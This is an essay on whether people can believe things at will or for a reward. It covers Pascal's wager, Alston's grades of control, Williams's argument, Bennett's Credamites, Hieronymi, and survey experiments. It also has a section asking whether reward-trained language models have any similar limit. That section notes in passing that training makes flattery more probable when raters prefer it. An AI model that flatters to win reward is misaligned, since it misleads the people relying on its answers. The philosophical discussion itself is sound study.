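# Doxastic involuntarism: why people cannot believe for a reward, and whether trained AI systems have any such limit

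## What does it mean to believe something at will?

Doxastic involuntarism is the thesis that people cannot form beliefs at will. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief" and comes from the Greek word for opinion.) Doxastic voluntarism is the opposing thesis that people have voluntary control over at least some of their beliefs. If involuntarism is true, a person who would benefit from holding a belief cannot adopt it simply by deciding to. Philosophers have taken both sides since antiquity. The classic illustration of the difficulty of believing at will comes from a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God.

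In *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal addresses someone who thinks reason cannot settle whether God exists. He asks them to treat the question as a bet that nobody can decline. At even odds, staking one life to win two is a fair bet, and refusing to stake one to win three would be foolish. Here the prize is an infinity of happy life and the stake is finite, so betting on God is right even at long odds, provided they are not infinitely long. In modern terms, any probability above zero that God exists, multiplied by an infinite prize, exceeds every finite stake.

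The other speaker in the dialogue grants all this but says he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same trouble, rather than to try harder. They began by "acting as if they believe, taking the holy water, having masses said". Pascal promises that doing the same will naturally bring about belief and dull the man's sharpness. The man answers that this is what he is afraid of.

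Even a reader who rejects the theology or the probability reasoning in Pascal's wager can recognise the predicament of the man Pascal addresses. He is convinced that believing in God would benefit him, but he does not believe.

### Reasons, acceptance and imagination

An evidential reason for believing a proposition bears on whether it is true, while a practical reason bears on whether believing it would be good or useful. The wager supplies only a practical reason, since the size of the prize does not make God's existence more probable. The doubter does ask for evidence, some way to see the faces of the cards, and Pascal refers him to Scripture. But that evidence does not convince him, and the practical reason cannot make him believe. The philosopher William Alston has posed the same challenge with a large sum of money in place of heaven.

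To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and the belief then guides what a person infers and does. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* describes belief as a set of tendencies. Someone who believes a proposition *p* tends to say yes when asked whether *p*, to feel that *p* is true when considering it, to believe what seems to follow from *p*, to use *p* as a premise, to be surprised on learning that *p* is false, and to act in ways that would be appropriate if *p* were true.

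Acceptance is acting or reasoning as if a proposition were true, whether or not one believes it. On Alston's account, it brings with it every tendency on the list except the feeling that *p* is the case. Accepting is a mental act that a person can decide to perform at a particular time, whereas beliefs are "items we find ourselves with". Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who has to guess the opposing quarterback's next play. From experience, the captain settles on a run into the middle of the line and arranges his players to meet it, without feeling sure that it will come. He accepts that the run is coming but does not, in the full sense, believe it. Acceptance has limits too, since the captain could not accept that the quarterback will take the ball and run the wrong way.

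Like the captain, Pascal's doubter in his first weeks at mass behaves as a believer would but lacks the conviction. So a person who reports having decided to believe something may only have decided to accept it. Several philosophers explain away apparent cases of voluntary belief in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024). Belief and acceptance produce so much of the same behaviour that we often cannot tell which one someone has by watching what they do.

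Imagination is easier to distinguish from belief. Most people can picture a pine tree whenever they like without committing themselves to any belief about an actual tree. Aristotle wrote in *On the Soul* that we can imagine whenever we wish but are not free in forming opinions. His reason, which is rather obscure, was that an opinion must be either true or false.

### Four grades of control

In a 1988 paper, Alston distinguished four grades of control over belief. His terms are standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows his outline.

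A person has basic control over what they can do just by deciding to, without doing anything else first. Raising an arm is the usual example. Basic control over belief would let Pascal's doubter become convinced that God exists immediately upon deciding to believe it.

Non-basic immediate control covers what a person can do right away by doing something else, if outside conditions allow it. Opening a door is an example, because the hinges have to work. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone holding a book, who can open it at page 3, read the first word and at once have a belief about what that word is. But she controls only whether she forms a belief about the word, because what is printed on the page determines which belief she forms. According to a course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), Alston similarly replied that searching for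 evidence gives a person, at most, control over taking some attitude or other to the question.

People can acquire a belief on demand when they control the fact it concerns. Someone who wants to believe that the lights in her office are on can flip the switch, an example that *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi 2009) takes from Richard Feldman. She gets the belief only because she has made it true and can see that it is true. Most propositions can't be made true this way. Alston writes that if he tried to make himself believe right away that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts (the capital is Boston), he "wouldn't know what button to push".

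Long-range control is the kind people have over their weight or over learning an instrument, where they work at the result over weeks or years, with other activities in between. Someone might try to acquire a belief this way by reading only one side, spending time with believers and avoiding everyone else. Alston doubted that people have this sort of control over belief. According to the handout, he held that control requires that attempts usually succeed, and he thought that attempts to produce a particular belief very rarely do.

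Indirect influence is looser still, since a person can exert it without aiming at any particular result. Someone who moves abroad may pick up the local accent, and someone who spends more time with relatives whose politics differ from hers may find her own views shifting. Alston seems also to have included some deliberate attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the advice about masses and holy water may belong here, since a person can follow it faithfully and never come to believe.

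*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* objects that Alston's scheme runs together two distinctions, one about how long a thing takes and one about whether a person's actions cause the result or constitute it. Writing a dissertation and attending mass both take a long time, but the writing is itself the thing done, whereas any belief that comes from attending mass is an effect of the attendance. The objection is fair, and it applies to believing for a reward. Pascal's doubter can go to church for the sake of the prize, but belief, if it comes, is a later effect of going.

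### Which control is in dispute

Hardly anyone denies that people have some indirect control over their beliefs, meaning the ability to bring something about by taking steps that tend to produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* describes a consensus on the point. The argument is about direct control, the ability to bring something about immediately, by deciding to, with no further step. This is Alston's basic control under its current name. (Alston himself stretched the word "direct" to cover doors and light switches, which many writers now count as indirect.)

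Involuntarism is a claim about every belief, so a single genuine case of believing at will would refute it. It is nevertheless the majority view by a wide margin. Roeber, who argues against it in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, concedes this but complains that philosophers commonly treat the thesis as a given that needs no argument. He also cites work by Turri, Rose and Buckwalter showing that it conflicts with the intuitions of people outside philosophy.

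Introspection has not settled the matter either. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, thought any honest person would find by experience that he cannot make himself believe one side of an open question by willing it. Three centuries later, Descartes consulted his own experience and concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we have voluntary control over whether we assent to anything not completely certain.

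Some of the disagreement arises because authors define "voluntary" differently. Many mean direct control. Others, including Roeber, mean parity with action, that people can believe things in the same way that they can do things. On his definition, a person does something at will if she decides to do it and her intention directly causes her to do it. He leaves aside whether the decision itself was free, so that the question about belief can be answered without first settling the one about free will.

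Other authors take believing at will to mean believing intentionally. In *Believing intentionally*, Steup (2017) defends this possibility with examples in which people weigh reasons for and against a proposition, decide what attitude to take, and acquire that attitude because of the decision. A stricter definition requires believing intentionally for a practical reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hieronymi among the supporters of this definition.

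The differences between these definitions affect whether people can believe for a reward. Even if Steup is right about deliberation, people may still be able to decide what to believe only in light of the evidence, and that ability would not help Pascal's doubter believe for a reward.

Hieronymi raises a different difficulty by separating whether something is voluntary from whether a person can do it in a single step. Someone with a godlike power to produce soup by deciding that there be soup would make it more easily than a cook does, but no more voluntarily. Similarly, a person who could give herself a belief just by deciding to would be making herself believe very quickly, but in Hieronymi's sense she would still not be believing at will. This may be the correct account of the concept, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a reward for believing, because she would have the belief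 and so get the reward. For reward, the important ability is therefore direct control of belief for practical reasons, whatever it is called. Philosophers also disagree about whether people lack this control because of contingent facts about human minds or, as Bernard Williams argued, because of what belief is.

Most of this literature concerns outright belief, in which a person takes a proposition to be true. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone might believe both that one plus one is two and that it will rain tomorrow, with a credence of 1 in the sum and 0.85 in the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether she could raise the 0.85 to 0.9 for a reward as a separate and underexplored question. It also raises the possibility that people have more control over giving up a belief, and becoming undecided, than over forming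 one.

### How training shapes an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, also outputs numbers between 0 and 1. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. The parameters start at random values, and an automatic procedure changes them to improve a score. The procedure computes the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the score. It then moves the parameters a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times.

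Training a language model usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each prediction, called the prediction loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the text. Whether anyone would welcome a prediction, or profit from it, doesn't affect the penalty. But the loss measures only how accurately the model predicts text, so where people often write something false, predicting the falsehood lowers the loss.

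Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model now produces whole answers or carries out tasks, and each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward. The reward may come from a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks, for instance, whether code runs correctly. Training then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable and low-reward attempts less probable. The reward scores results or behaviour, and it need not depend on accuracy. It does when a checking program gives credit only for correct answers, but if raters prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, training makes flattery more probable.

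Both stages usually alter the same parameters, so a later signal that may have nothing to do with truth can change what a model came to represent about the world during pretraining. The model does not have to decide anything for this to happen. The works discussed above concern human belief. Applying their question to trained models is an inference that depends on whether a model has anything that can properly be called a belief and whether anything in its training corresponds to a will.

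People cannot adopt a belief directly in order to gain a reward for holding it. Reinforcement learning changes a system's internal states because the changes increase reward, without an intermediate step like the religious rituals Pascal recommended to people who wanted to believe. The question is whether a system trained this way has any similar limit.

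## Does the nature of belief make believing at will impossible?

Most people cannot blush at will, but this seems to be an accident of human physiology, since we can easily imagine someone who could. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that, by contrast, no creature of any kind could believe at will, because nothing it could adopt at will would count as a belief. If he was right, Pascal's doubter wants to do something that no one could do.

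### Williams's argument

Williams's reasoning takes up a single paragraph. Barbara Winters broke it into steps in 1979, and Buckareff (2014), in *Deciding to Believe Redux*, reproduces her version. With Williams's starting point added and her steps condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Beliefs aim at truth: to believe something is to take it to be true.
2. To acquire a belief at will is to acquire it, in full consciousness, whether or not it is true.
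3. Someone who has done this cannot afterwards, in full consciousness, regard the result as a belief of hers and also think that she acquired it at will.
4. If she can never think this about any belief, she cannot know that she is able to acquire beliefs at will.
5. Anyone who is able to acquire beliefs at will must know that she is able to.
6. Therefore nobody can acquire beliefs at will.

Suppose someone offers a traveller money to believe that his flight will leave on time. He wills the belief and seems to get it. Then he asks himself why he believes it, and the only answer he can find is the money. But the money has no bearing on when the plane leaves, so it is hard to see how he can keep believing that it will leave on time. If he does, he must have forgotten how he came to believe it.

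Williams also hinted that the problem arises earlier, when the traveller makes his choice. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), an earlier handout from the course mentioned above, treats this as a separate argument and finds an ambiguity in it. "Choosing to believe it whether or not it is true" could mean choosing to have a kind of belief that involves no concern for truth, which may not exist. It could also mean choosing, without caring about the truth, to have an ordinary belief. The traveller wants an ordinary belief, and that is a coherent thing to want. Williams's case therefore depends on what happens after the choice.

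### Testing the premises

It is hard to say what Premise 1 means, even though it sounds like a truism. Williams had three things in mind: that we can assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is the same as believing that it is true, and that saying "I believe it" is a qualified way of asserting it. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* points out that we can also assess a supposition as true or false, and that to suppose something for the sake of argument is to suppose that it is true. Yet suppositions presumably don't aim at truth.

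A modest voluntarist will reject premise 2, because she holds that people can choose what to believe only when the evidence leaves a question open. A person with that limited power could not believe things regardless of whether they are true. Winters still thought the condition belonged in the argument, because the dispute is about someone who decides what to believe without asking whether it is true. Such a person might adopt whatever her friends believe, or pick her beliefs at random. Anyone who wants to believe something purely for a reward is in the same position, so premise 2 can stand in that case.

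Winters objects to premise 3 on the grounds that a person can acquire a belief for one reason and keep it for another. Suppose a woman wills herself to believe that her business partner is honest, and a month later an audit gives her good evidence that he is. She can now say without difficulty that she believes he is honest and that she first acquired the belief at will.

Winters did think that something close to premise 3 is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her more modest thesis is that nobody can think both that she believes something and that the belief arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. Jones quotes a similar remark by Barry Stroud, that we cannot accept some explanations of a belief's origin while continuing to hold the belief. This would explain why the traveller cannot keep his belief while he clearly remembers the money, if nothing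 else supports the belief, but it would not show that he could never have acquired it.

Premise 4 assumes that people learn what they can do only by knowingly doing it. Winters replied that they can also infer it from other things they know about themselves, or hear about it from reliable witnesses. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* adds the example of forgetting. People know that they can forget things, although nobody can know of a particular fact that she has forgotten it and still not remembered it. The handout also includes a reply on Williams's behalf, that forgetting is not an action. Perhaps we do learn what actions we can perform by knowingly performing them.

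Against premise 5, Winters argued that someone could have the power to believe at will without knowing it. She imagined a person who wants, without realizing it, to believe something, and who forms an intention that causes the belief. When this person looks inward, she finds enough evidence for the belief to explain why she still holds it, and she never discovers what started it. Buckareff is uneasy about this because using an ability intentionally seems to require having been aware of it at some point. His unease looks justified, since I don't see how a person could raise her arm intentionally with no idea that she can move it. But this defends only premise 5, and the argument also needs premise 4.

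### The Credamites

Jonathan Bennett was as convinced as Williams that belief could not be voluntary. He set out to explain why in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, but he began the paper by admitting that he had failed and that belief might be voluntary after all. One obstacle was a story of his own, which Hieronymi quotes at length.

The people of Credam can decide to believe things. Occasionally one of them notices that he does not believe something and that it would be good if he did, and he gives in to temptation and wills himself to believe it. He then forgets that he got the belief this way.

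Bennett limited the Credamites' power to believe at will. A Credamite can will a belief only if he has already considered it and thought there was some evidence for it. He found the evidence against it stronger, but could sanely have come down either way. He cannot will a belief if forgetting that he did so would force him to revise his other beliefs drastically. If someone later tells him that he willed the belief, he either refuses to accept this or loses the belief. A Credamite who took money for a belief would presumably have to forget the bargain too.

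The story is a counterexample to premise 4. No Credamite ever has a belief that he remembers willing, as premise 3 requires. Every Credamite also knows that he has the power, as premise 5 requires, because he knows that he sometimes uses it. So a person can know that he acquires beliefs at will without being able to identify any of his present beliefs as one of them, which Williams had assumed was impossible.

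The forgetting and the need for some evidence arise because beliefs purport to represent reality. Williams was therefore right that this feature of belief limits what the will could do, but the limit does not make believing at will impossible. A Credamite could not make himself believe that the United States is a British colony, but he could believe any rewarded answer for which he already saw some evidence.

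### The change of perspective

In 1994 Dion Scott-Kakures gave another argument that nobody can believe at will as a basic action, the way people raise an arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his argument compares a person's outlook just before and just after she wills a belief.

Suppose a juror wills herself to believe that the defendant is guilty. Beforehand, her view of the case does not support that conclusion, which is why she has to will it. Afterwards, his guilt is part of her view of the case. Scott-Kakures argued that she could not have good reason to believe that she had moved herself from the earlier outlook to the later one simply by willing it. There has to be a blind spot between the two, in which she neither guides nor monitors what happens to her. A person who raises her arm guides it on the way up, and Scott-Kakures held that every basic action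 needs this kind of guidance. If he is right, the juror may end up with the belief, but she did not acquire it by a basic action.

Dana Radcliffe replied in 1997 that the juror need not regard the belief as unjustified beforehand. She can lack the belief and still think the evidence would allow it. In that case she can see which belief she is aiming for, and the blind spot may disappear.

Radcliffe's reply seems right for close cases, which are the only cases in which Bennett's Credamites can believe at will. It helps much less with someone trying to believe something she finds absurd. The belief she intends to form is unjustified from her current perspective, so Scott-Kakures's difficulty remains.

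### What it means for belief to aim at truth

Perhaps Williams's argument failed because he did not say enough about what it means for belief to aim at truth, and a fuller account would exclude the Credamites. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) considers two such accounts. David Velleman explained the aim by a mechanism, taking a belief to be a state that our psychological systems regulate so that it tracks the truth. Ralph Wedgwood took the aim to be a norm that a belief is correct only if its content is true.

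Neither account shows that a Credamite could not believe at will. He could give himself a state that his mind then regulates for truth as usual, adjusting it as new evidence comes in. That state would fit Velleman's description even though it began with an act of will. It is also unclear how a norm could prevent him from forming a belief this way. Just as spelling rules do not prevent misspelling, a rule that makes false beliefs incorrect does not make them impossible to acquire.

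On a more literal reading, the aim belongs to a person who is working out what to believe. Nishi Shah observed that when someone asks herself whether to believe a proposition *p*, that question "seems to collapse into the question whether *p* is true" (quoted in Buckareff). Someone wondering whether to believe that it will rain normally begins by looking at the sky, not by asking what the belief would do for her. Shah claimed that the nature of such deliberation requires this, and that it is not just a habit of human minds.

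Vermaire (2022), in *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism*, reconstructs an argument that Shah and Velleman made in a joint 2005 paper. The concept of belief includes truth as its norm. To deliberate about whether to do something is to reason with the aim of meeting the norms for doing it. So to deliberate about whether to believe a proposition is to reason with the aim of believing it if, and only if, it is true. While someone is deliberating in this sense, only reasons that she thinks bear on the proposition's truth can move her.

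Vermaire accepts every step of Shah and Velleman's argument but finds the conclusion trivial. His objection uses Susanna Rinard's case in which a rich eccentric will rescue trapped miners only if the miners believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. One miner explains that when he deliberates, in Shah and Velleman's sense, he can consider only evidence about the stars. The others would tell him to stop deliberating and try some other kind of thinking. Shah and Velleman have shown that one way of making up one's mind excludes practical reasons, but not that it is the only way.

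Buckareff tries to close this gap by describing the alternative in detail. His agent is aware of everything she does. She weighs the practical reasons for believing something, decides to believe it for those reasons alone, and notices her decision causing the belief. Buckareff argues that she could never complete the last step. Up to the moment of decision, she has considered only whether the belief is worth having. If asked whether it was true, she would have no answer, so she does not yet believe it. She could get further only by doing something else to produce the belief, which would be indirect control. He admits that people sometimes form beliefs on a hunch, but only if they treat the hunch as some evidence.

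Much of this is persuasive as a description of what it is like to try. But Buckareff relies on the principle that a person who becomes aware of a belief and can identify no evidence for it will find it impossible "(or at least very difficult)" to keep believing it. That qualification weakens his case, because if it is only very difficult to keep believing, the process he describes may also be only very difficult. That would be a fact about human psychology, whereas he set out to show that the process was conceptually impossible.

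### Hieronymi and the two questions

Hieronymi starts from the idea that people are answerable for their beliefs and intentions. Someone who believes that the butler committed the murder owes us reasons for thinking he did, and someone who intends to make soup owes us reasons for thinking it worth making. On this account, to believe a proposition is to have settled whether it is true, and to intend an action is to have settled whether to do it.

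A reason is a consideration that bears on some question, and a person who finds it convincing settles the question she takes it to bear on. Suppose a witness will die unless she gives convincing testimony that the butler is innocent. She does not believe he is innocent, and she is a terrible liar. This gives her an excellent practical reason to believe he is innocent, and it completely convinces her that the belief would be good to have. She may then form an intention to get herself to believe it. But she has not settled whether the butler is innocent, so she does not believe that he is.

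To believe at will, she would have to settle whether he is innocent by finding convincing a reason that she does not herself take to settle it. Hieronymi compares this to subtracting two by adding one. (A belief that would make itself true is a special case, since there the effects of believing do bear on whether it is true.)

Hieronymi accepts that the Credamites are possible but denies that they believe at will. Suppose a Credamite decides to believe that his friend is loyal, but his power fails and no belief forms. We could ask him why he wanted the belief, but it would make no sense to ask why he thinks his friend is loyal, because he doesn't think so. By contrast, once someone decides to make soup, we can ask him to justify everything that making soup involves, such as dirtying a pot, even if he never starts cooking. Hieronymi concludes that the Credamite's action is making himself believe,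 and that the belief is a product of that action rather than part of it, as soup is a product of cooking.

Truth matters less in Hieronymi's account than in Williams's. She holds that the same limit applies to any attitude a person forms by answering a question other than whether to have that attitude, including intention, trust, resentment and pride. Suppose a woman's partner is unhappy that she doesn't intend to marry him. She would gladly have the intention for his sake, as long as no wedding followed, and she has a way of making sure that none would. She still cannot form it, because she doesn't regard his unhappiness as a good enough reason to marry.

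### Does this prove too much?

Kieran Setiya objected that Hieronymi's argument, if it worked, would show that people cannot even intend to form a belief, which he thought they plainly can. Someone might intend to form a certain belief next month, for example, without yet having considered how. Setiya suspected that Hieronymi had overlooked the difference between believing, which is a state like being tall, and forming a belief, which is something a person can finish doing.

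Hieronymi resists the comparison with being tall. She says her beliefs are her continuing view of what is so, not something stored in her mind as last week's lecture is stored on a hard drive. Even if she grants the distinction, she accepts the result that Setiya found absurd. A person can intend to investigate a question, to think about it, or to cause herself to believe one answer, but she cannot intend to answer it in a particular way, as if answering were an ordinary action. This reply fits Setiya's example well, because a person who has yet to consider how she will form a belief next month seems to be planning to cause herself to have it.

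Setiya took believing at will to mean forming a belief intentionally while thinking, throughout, that the belief would be unjustified. He claimed that nobody can hold a belief she considers unjustified, and that anyone who does something intentionally believes that she is doing it, or at least taking steps towards it. He concluded that a person could believe at will only if she were confused or failed to notice what she was doing.

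Hieronymi doubts both claims. Someone having an affair may be convinced that her lover will leave his wife, while fully aware that she has no grounds for thinking so. And people take revenge or flirt on purpose without admitting to themselves that they are doing it. If the woman in the affair has no doubts and plans her life around her lover leaving his wife, it is hard to see what more a belief would need, though Setiya would say that she has only a nagging thought. Winters's principle is safer than Setiya's here, because the woman can think her belief unjustified without thinking that it has nothing to do with the truth.

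Vermaire disputes the step in Hieronymi's argument where the Credamite's power is supposed to fail. Even if an intention to form a belief does not yet commit the Credamite to the belief's being true, it may still commit him to making that further commitment, which he makes when he carries out the intention. Promises work the same way. Someone who intends to promise to help a friend move house is not bound to help until she makes the promise, and promising is as intentional as any action.

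The comparison with promising answers the argument from the failed Credamite, but it is less effective against Hieronymi's point about reasons. A person can make a binding promise for any reason, including money. The dispute is over whether she can also form a belief for any reason, so the analogy cannot settle it.

Vermaire also replies to the point about reasons. Nobody can be convinced by a reason while it does not convince her, but that leaves open whether she could decide now to find it convincing a moment later. Vermaire imagines a pill that changes a person's standards of evidence, so that her football team's losing record seems to support the prediction that it will win the championship. The person takes the pill in order to believe this prediction, and she then forms the belief by finding her existing evidence convincing.

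An involuntarist will say she only brought it about that she found the evidence convincing. Vermaire asks why that distinction should matter. People who arrange to play grunge together in a garage both bring it about that they are in a band and form a band. The involuntarist could define forming a belief more narrowly, as being convinced by one's present evidence under one's present standards, and perhaps nobody can do that at will. But a trapped miner would have no reason to care whether his standards stayed the same.

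Hagit Benbaji raised a different worry about explanations that make intention as involuntary as belief. Actions are the standard example of what people do at will, so an explanation of why we cannot believe at will must not also imply that we cannot act at will. Benbaji argued that explanations based on norms or reasons fail this test, and she returned to Williams's idea that truth explains the difference between belief and action.

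Hieronymi's account contains a possible defence. The relevant question for an action is whether to do it, so anything that counts in favour of the action is a reason of the right kind. But she concedes that this doesn't hold under some descriptions of actions. A reward for kindness, for example, gives a person a reason to help kindly, but help given for that reason would not be kind. Her account may therefore group some actions with belief. I don't think it fails Benbaji's test, since the person can still help at will, but the boundary between action and belief becomes less clear.

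Vermaire reports Benbaji's own explanation as being that a believer must see her belief as caused by the fact it represents. If she formed the belief intentionally, she would know that her intention had caused it, and she could not also see it as caused by the fact. Vermaire answers that a condition on having a belief need not apply while a person is still forming it, just as a child can be building a sand castle before there is any castle.

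### Which minds do the arguments cover?

Most of these arguments apply only to a mind that knows why it holds the belief. Benbaji's and Setiya's arguments require a believer who is aware of what she is doing, and Buckareff limits his conclusion to conscious control. Winters's principle applies to people who think they hold a belief regardless of whether it is true. None of these arguments applies to someone who has forgotten, or never knew, where a belief came from. Bennett designed the Credamites to be like this, and an AI system that keeps no record of how training changed it might be in a similar position.

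Hieronymi's argument is more general, as she intends it to hold for all believers, whatever they know about themselves, although she says it depends on our present understanding of belief and action. Her central point is that a person cannot become convinced that something is true simply by appreciating a reason that she thinks shows only that believing it would be useful. I think this point survives the objections.

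This rules out less than it first appears to. After allowing for the Credamites, Hieronymi remarks that someone who only wants to engineer beliefs might find everything of interest in the limits Bennett described. She does not even insist on the forgetting. In an earlier paper, she considers a pill or an operation that leaves a person with a belief that the person also finds implausible. Such a state would be incoherent and unstable, but she writes that the obstacles to producing it "seem merely 'technological,' not conceptual".

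A mind could therefore have a mechanism that turned the prospect of a reward directly into a belief. The result would still be a belief, even though the mind had not inferred it from the reward. Humans do not seem to have such a mechanism, but if the Credamites are possible, the nature of belief cannot fully explain why we lack it.

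## What in human psychology stops people from believing for a reward?

*The barrier* here means people's inability to adopt a belief directly in order to get a reward for holding it. Philosophers who treat the barrier as a psychological fact usually begin with experience, and the best-known appeals to experience come from David Hume and William Alston.

### The argument from experience

In the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume observed that we can join a man's head to a horse's body in thought, but cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal ever existed. He used this to argue that beliefs do not differ from fictions by containing an extra idea that commands our assent. If they did, the mind could attach that idea to any fiction, because it can combine its ideas however it likes, and it would "be able to believe whatever it pleases", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia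 of Philosophy quotes.

Hume used the inability to believe at will as a premise in an argument about something else, while Alston rested his whole case on it. He asked readers whether they could, at that moment and just by deciding to, start believing that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. Readers who could not imagine wanting to were to suppose that someone had offered them $500,000,000 to believe it, and that they cared much more about the money than about the truth. Alston reported that he had no such power and doubted that any human being does. He thought we have no more direct control over believing than over secreting gastric juices.

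Sharon Ryan objects that people also fail to do things plainly under their control. A driver sees a mother and child walking down the road, considers whether to run them over, and immediately decides not to. She could not do it for a million dollars, yet she drives on of her own free will. The comparison is imperfect because the driver cannot bring herself to decide to turn the wheel. If she did decide, her hands would turn it, whereas Alston's reader has already decided to believe and no belief follows.

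Alston's example is a bigger problem, since his readers know that the United States is independent. Their failure to believe otherwise shows little about whether people can choose what to believe when the evidence is mixed. Carl Ginet describes someone fifty miles into a road trip who decides to believe that she locked her front door. Alston would say that she had no real choice about what to believe, or that she only accepted that the door was locked and planned her day accordingly. She may not be able to tell by introspection which description fits her.

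A person can tell by introspection that she tried to believe something and failed, but not why she failed. Introspection also cannot reveal an attempt that succeeded if she then forgot it, as Bennett's Credamites do. Alston's own failure to believe at will is weak evidence about everyone else.

### What people think they can choose to believe

To gather broader evidence from people outside philosophy, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018), in *Choosing and Refusing*, ran seven experiments with about 1,500 people in the United States, recruited online and paid 30 cents each. In most experiments, participants read a short story and rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

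One story comes close to Alston's offer. A governor tells his staff that to stay in his administration they must believe that a certain bill will pass. His chief of staff, Mrs. Platters, wants to stay, so she chooses to believe it. In other versions the governor demands one of nine other mental states, such as knowing that the bill will pass or wanting it to. The researchers divided 350 participants among the ten versions. On average, participants agreed most strongly that Mrs. Platters could choose to be in the required state when that state was belief (5.58). But their agreement that she now believed the bill would pass *because* she had chosen to was not significantly above the midpoint.

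Another 334 participants read a second story, in which Mrs. Platters chooses to believe that humans will discover intelligent extraterrestrials within her lifetime, because an expert on the radio has said that people with this belief are more satisfied with their lives. Participants' agreement averaged 6.0 for the statement that she could choose the belief and 4.97 for the statement that she now held it because of her choice.

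The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to these judgments. In one experiment, 213 participants judged whether a man named Malcolm believed it would rain the next day. When he chose to believe it despite a forecast of only a 5% chance, they largely agreed that he believed it (5.63). When the forecast gave a 95% chance and he refused to believe it, they largely denied that he believed it (2.54). Another experiment, with 128 participants, suggested that perception is harder to resist. When Malcolm read a weather report but refused to believe that it was raining, average agreement that he believed it was 2.48. When he refused to believe it after seeing what looked like raindrops on the window sill, the average was 3.94, which is almost neutral.

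Turri and colleagues also checked whether participants had immediate and genuine belief in mind. They told 104 people about Eric, who hears a stirring speech and chooses to believe that "we can do the impossible". One group mostly agreed that he immediately believed it (5.74), and another that he actually believed it (5.29). In the last experiment, 121 participants could tick "accepts" and "imagines" as well as "believes". Of the 60 who read that Eric chose to believe, 57 ticked "believes", as did 41 of the 61 who read that he chose to accept.

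The researchers concluded that voluntary belief is conceptually possible and that people probably do sometimes believe voluntarily. They argued that people are very good at working out what others believe, and could hardly be so good at it if they were badly wrong about how belief works. But someone can use her neighbours' beliefs to predict what they will do without understanding how they formed those beliefs.

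It is also unclear what the participants meant by choosing. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023), in *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?*, concluded from their own experiments that everyday talk of "chosen beliefs" is compatible with involuntarism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in those experiments tended to describe a belief as chosen even when someone had acquired it by obviously indirect means. In that everyday sense, Pascal's doubter would be choosing to believe if he went to mass until he was convinced. The word "immediately" in Eric's story does not fully resolve this, because a belief can arrive quickly and still depend on a further step, such as calling some inspiring examples to mind.

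The psychologists Cusimano and Goodwin reported in 2020 that people think they have less voluntary control over their own beliefs than others have over theirs. When judging others, participants tended to fall back on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything", according to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, the two also found across four studies that people credit others with at least moderate intentional control over a wide variety of mental states.

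This reverses a more general pattern. Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* reports the psychologist Emily Pronin's finding that people usually think they have more free will than others do. So a general habit of seeing other people as freer cannot explain what Cusimano and Goodwin found. A more likely explanation is that people know their own evidence and can feel it influencing what they believe, but often know little about why someone else holds a view. If so, their judgments about themselves are more reliable, and those judgments support Alston's view. Cusimano told PsyPost that other findings in psychology also suggest that people's sense of having little control is closer to the truth, but that psychologists had not settled the question.

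Later experiments help explain why people can seem to hold both views. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) propose that people think of reasoning as a process that a person can start but not override. They tested what this implies for beliefs, desires, intentions and choices in six studies. Participants thought that others could easily adopt a belief that their evidence supported, but could not reason their way to one that went against it unless they could change what seemed reasonable to them, for example by forgetting or suppressing some of what they knew. Many people who agree that Mrs. Platters can choose her belief may therefore be assuming that she can manage her evidence, which is a kind of indirect control.

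None of these experiments tested whether anyone can believe for a reward, because none of the participants tried to. They rated characters in stories or estimated what they and other people could do, so the results show only what people think about this ability. Alston did try, but he was only one man, and he judged his own result.

### Suspending judgment

Even if Alston's experience is typical, it could be due either to human psychology or to the nature of belief. Anthony Booth argued in 2017 that it is due to psychology, and he based his case on suspension of judgment, the state of being undecided about a question.

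According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Booth holds that if we cannot believe at will, we cannot suspend judgment at will either. Someone offered a fortune to become undecided about whether the United States is independent seems as stuck as Alston's reader. But the conceptual arguments against believing at will do not apply to her, because they rely on the idea that to believe something is to take it to be true, and an undecided person takes neither answer to be true. Booth thinks it would be odd if believing at will were impossible in principle while suspending judgment at will were impossible only because of a human limitation. He concludes that a contingent human limitation explains both.

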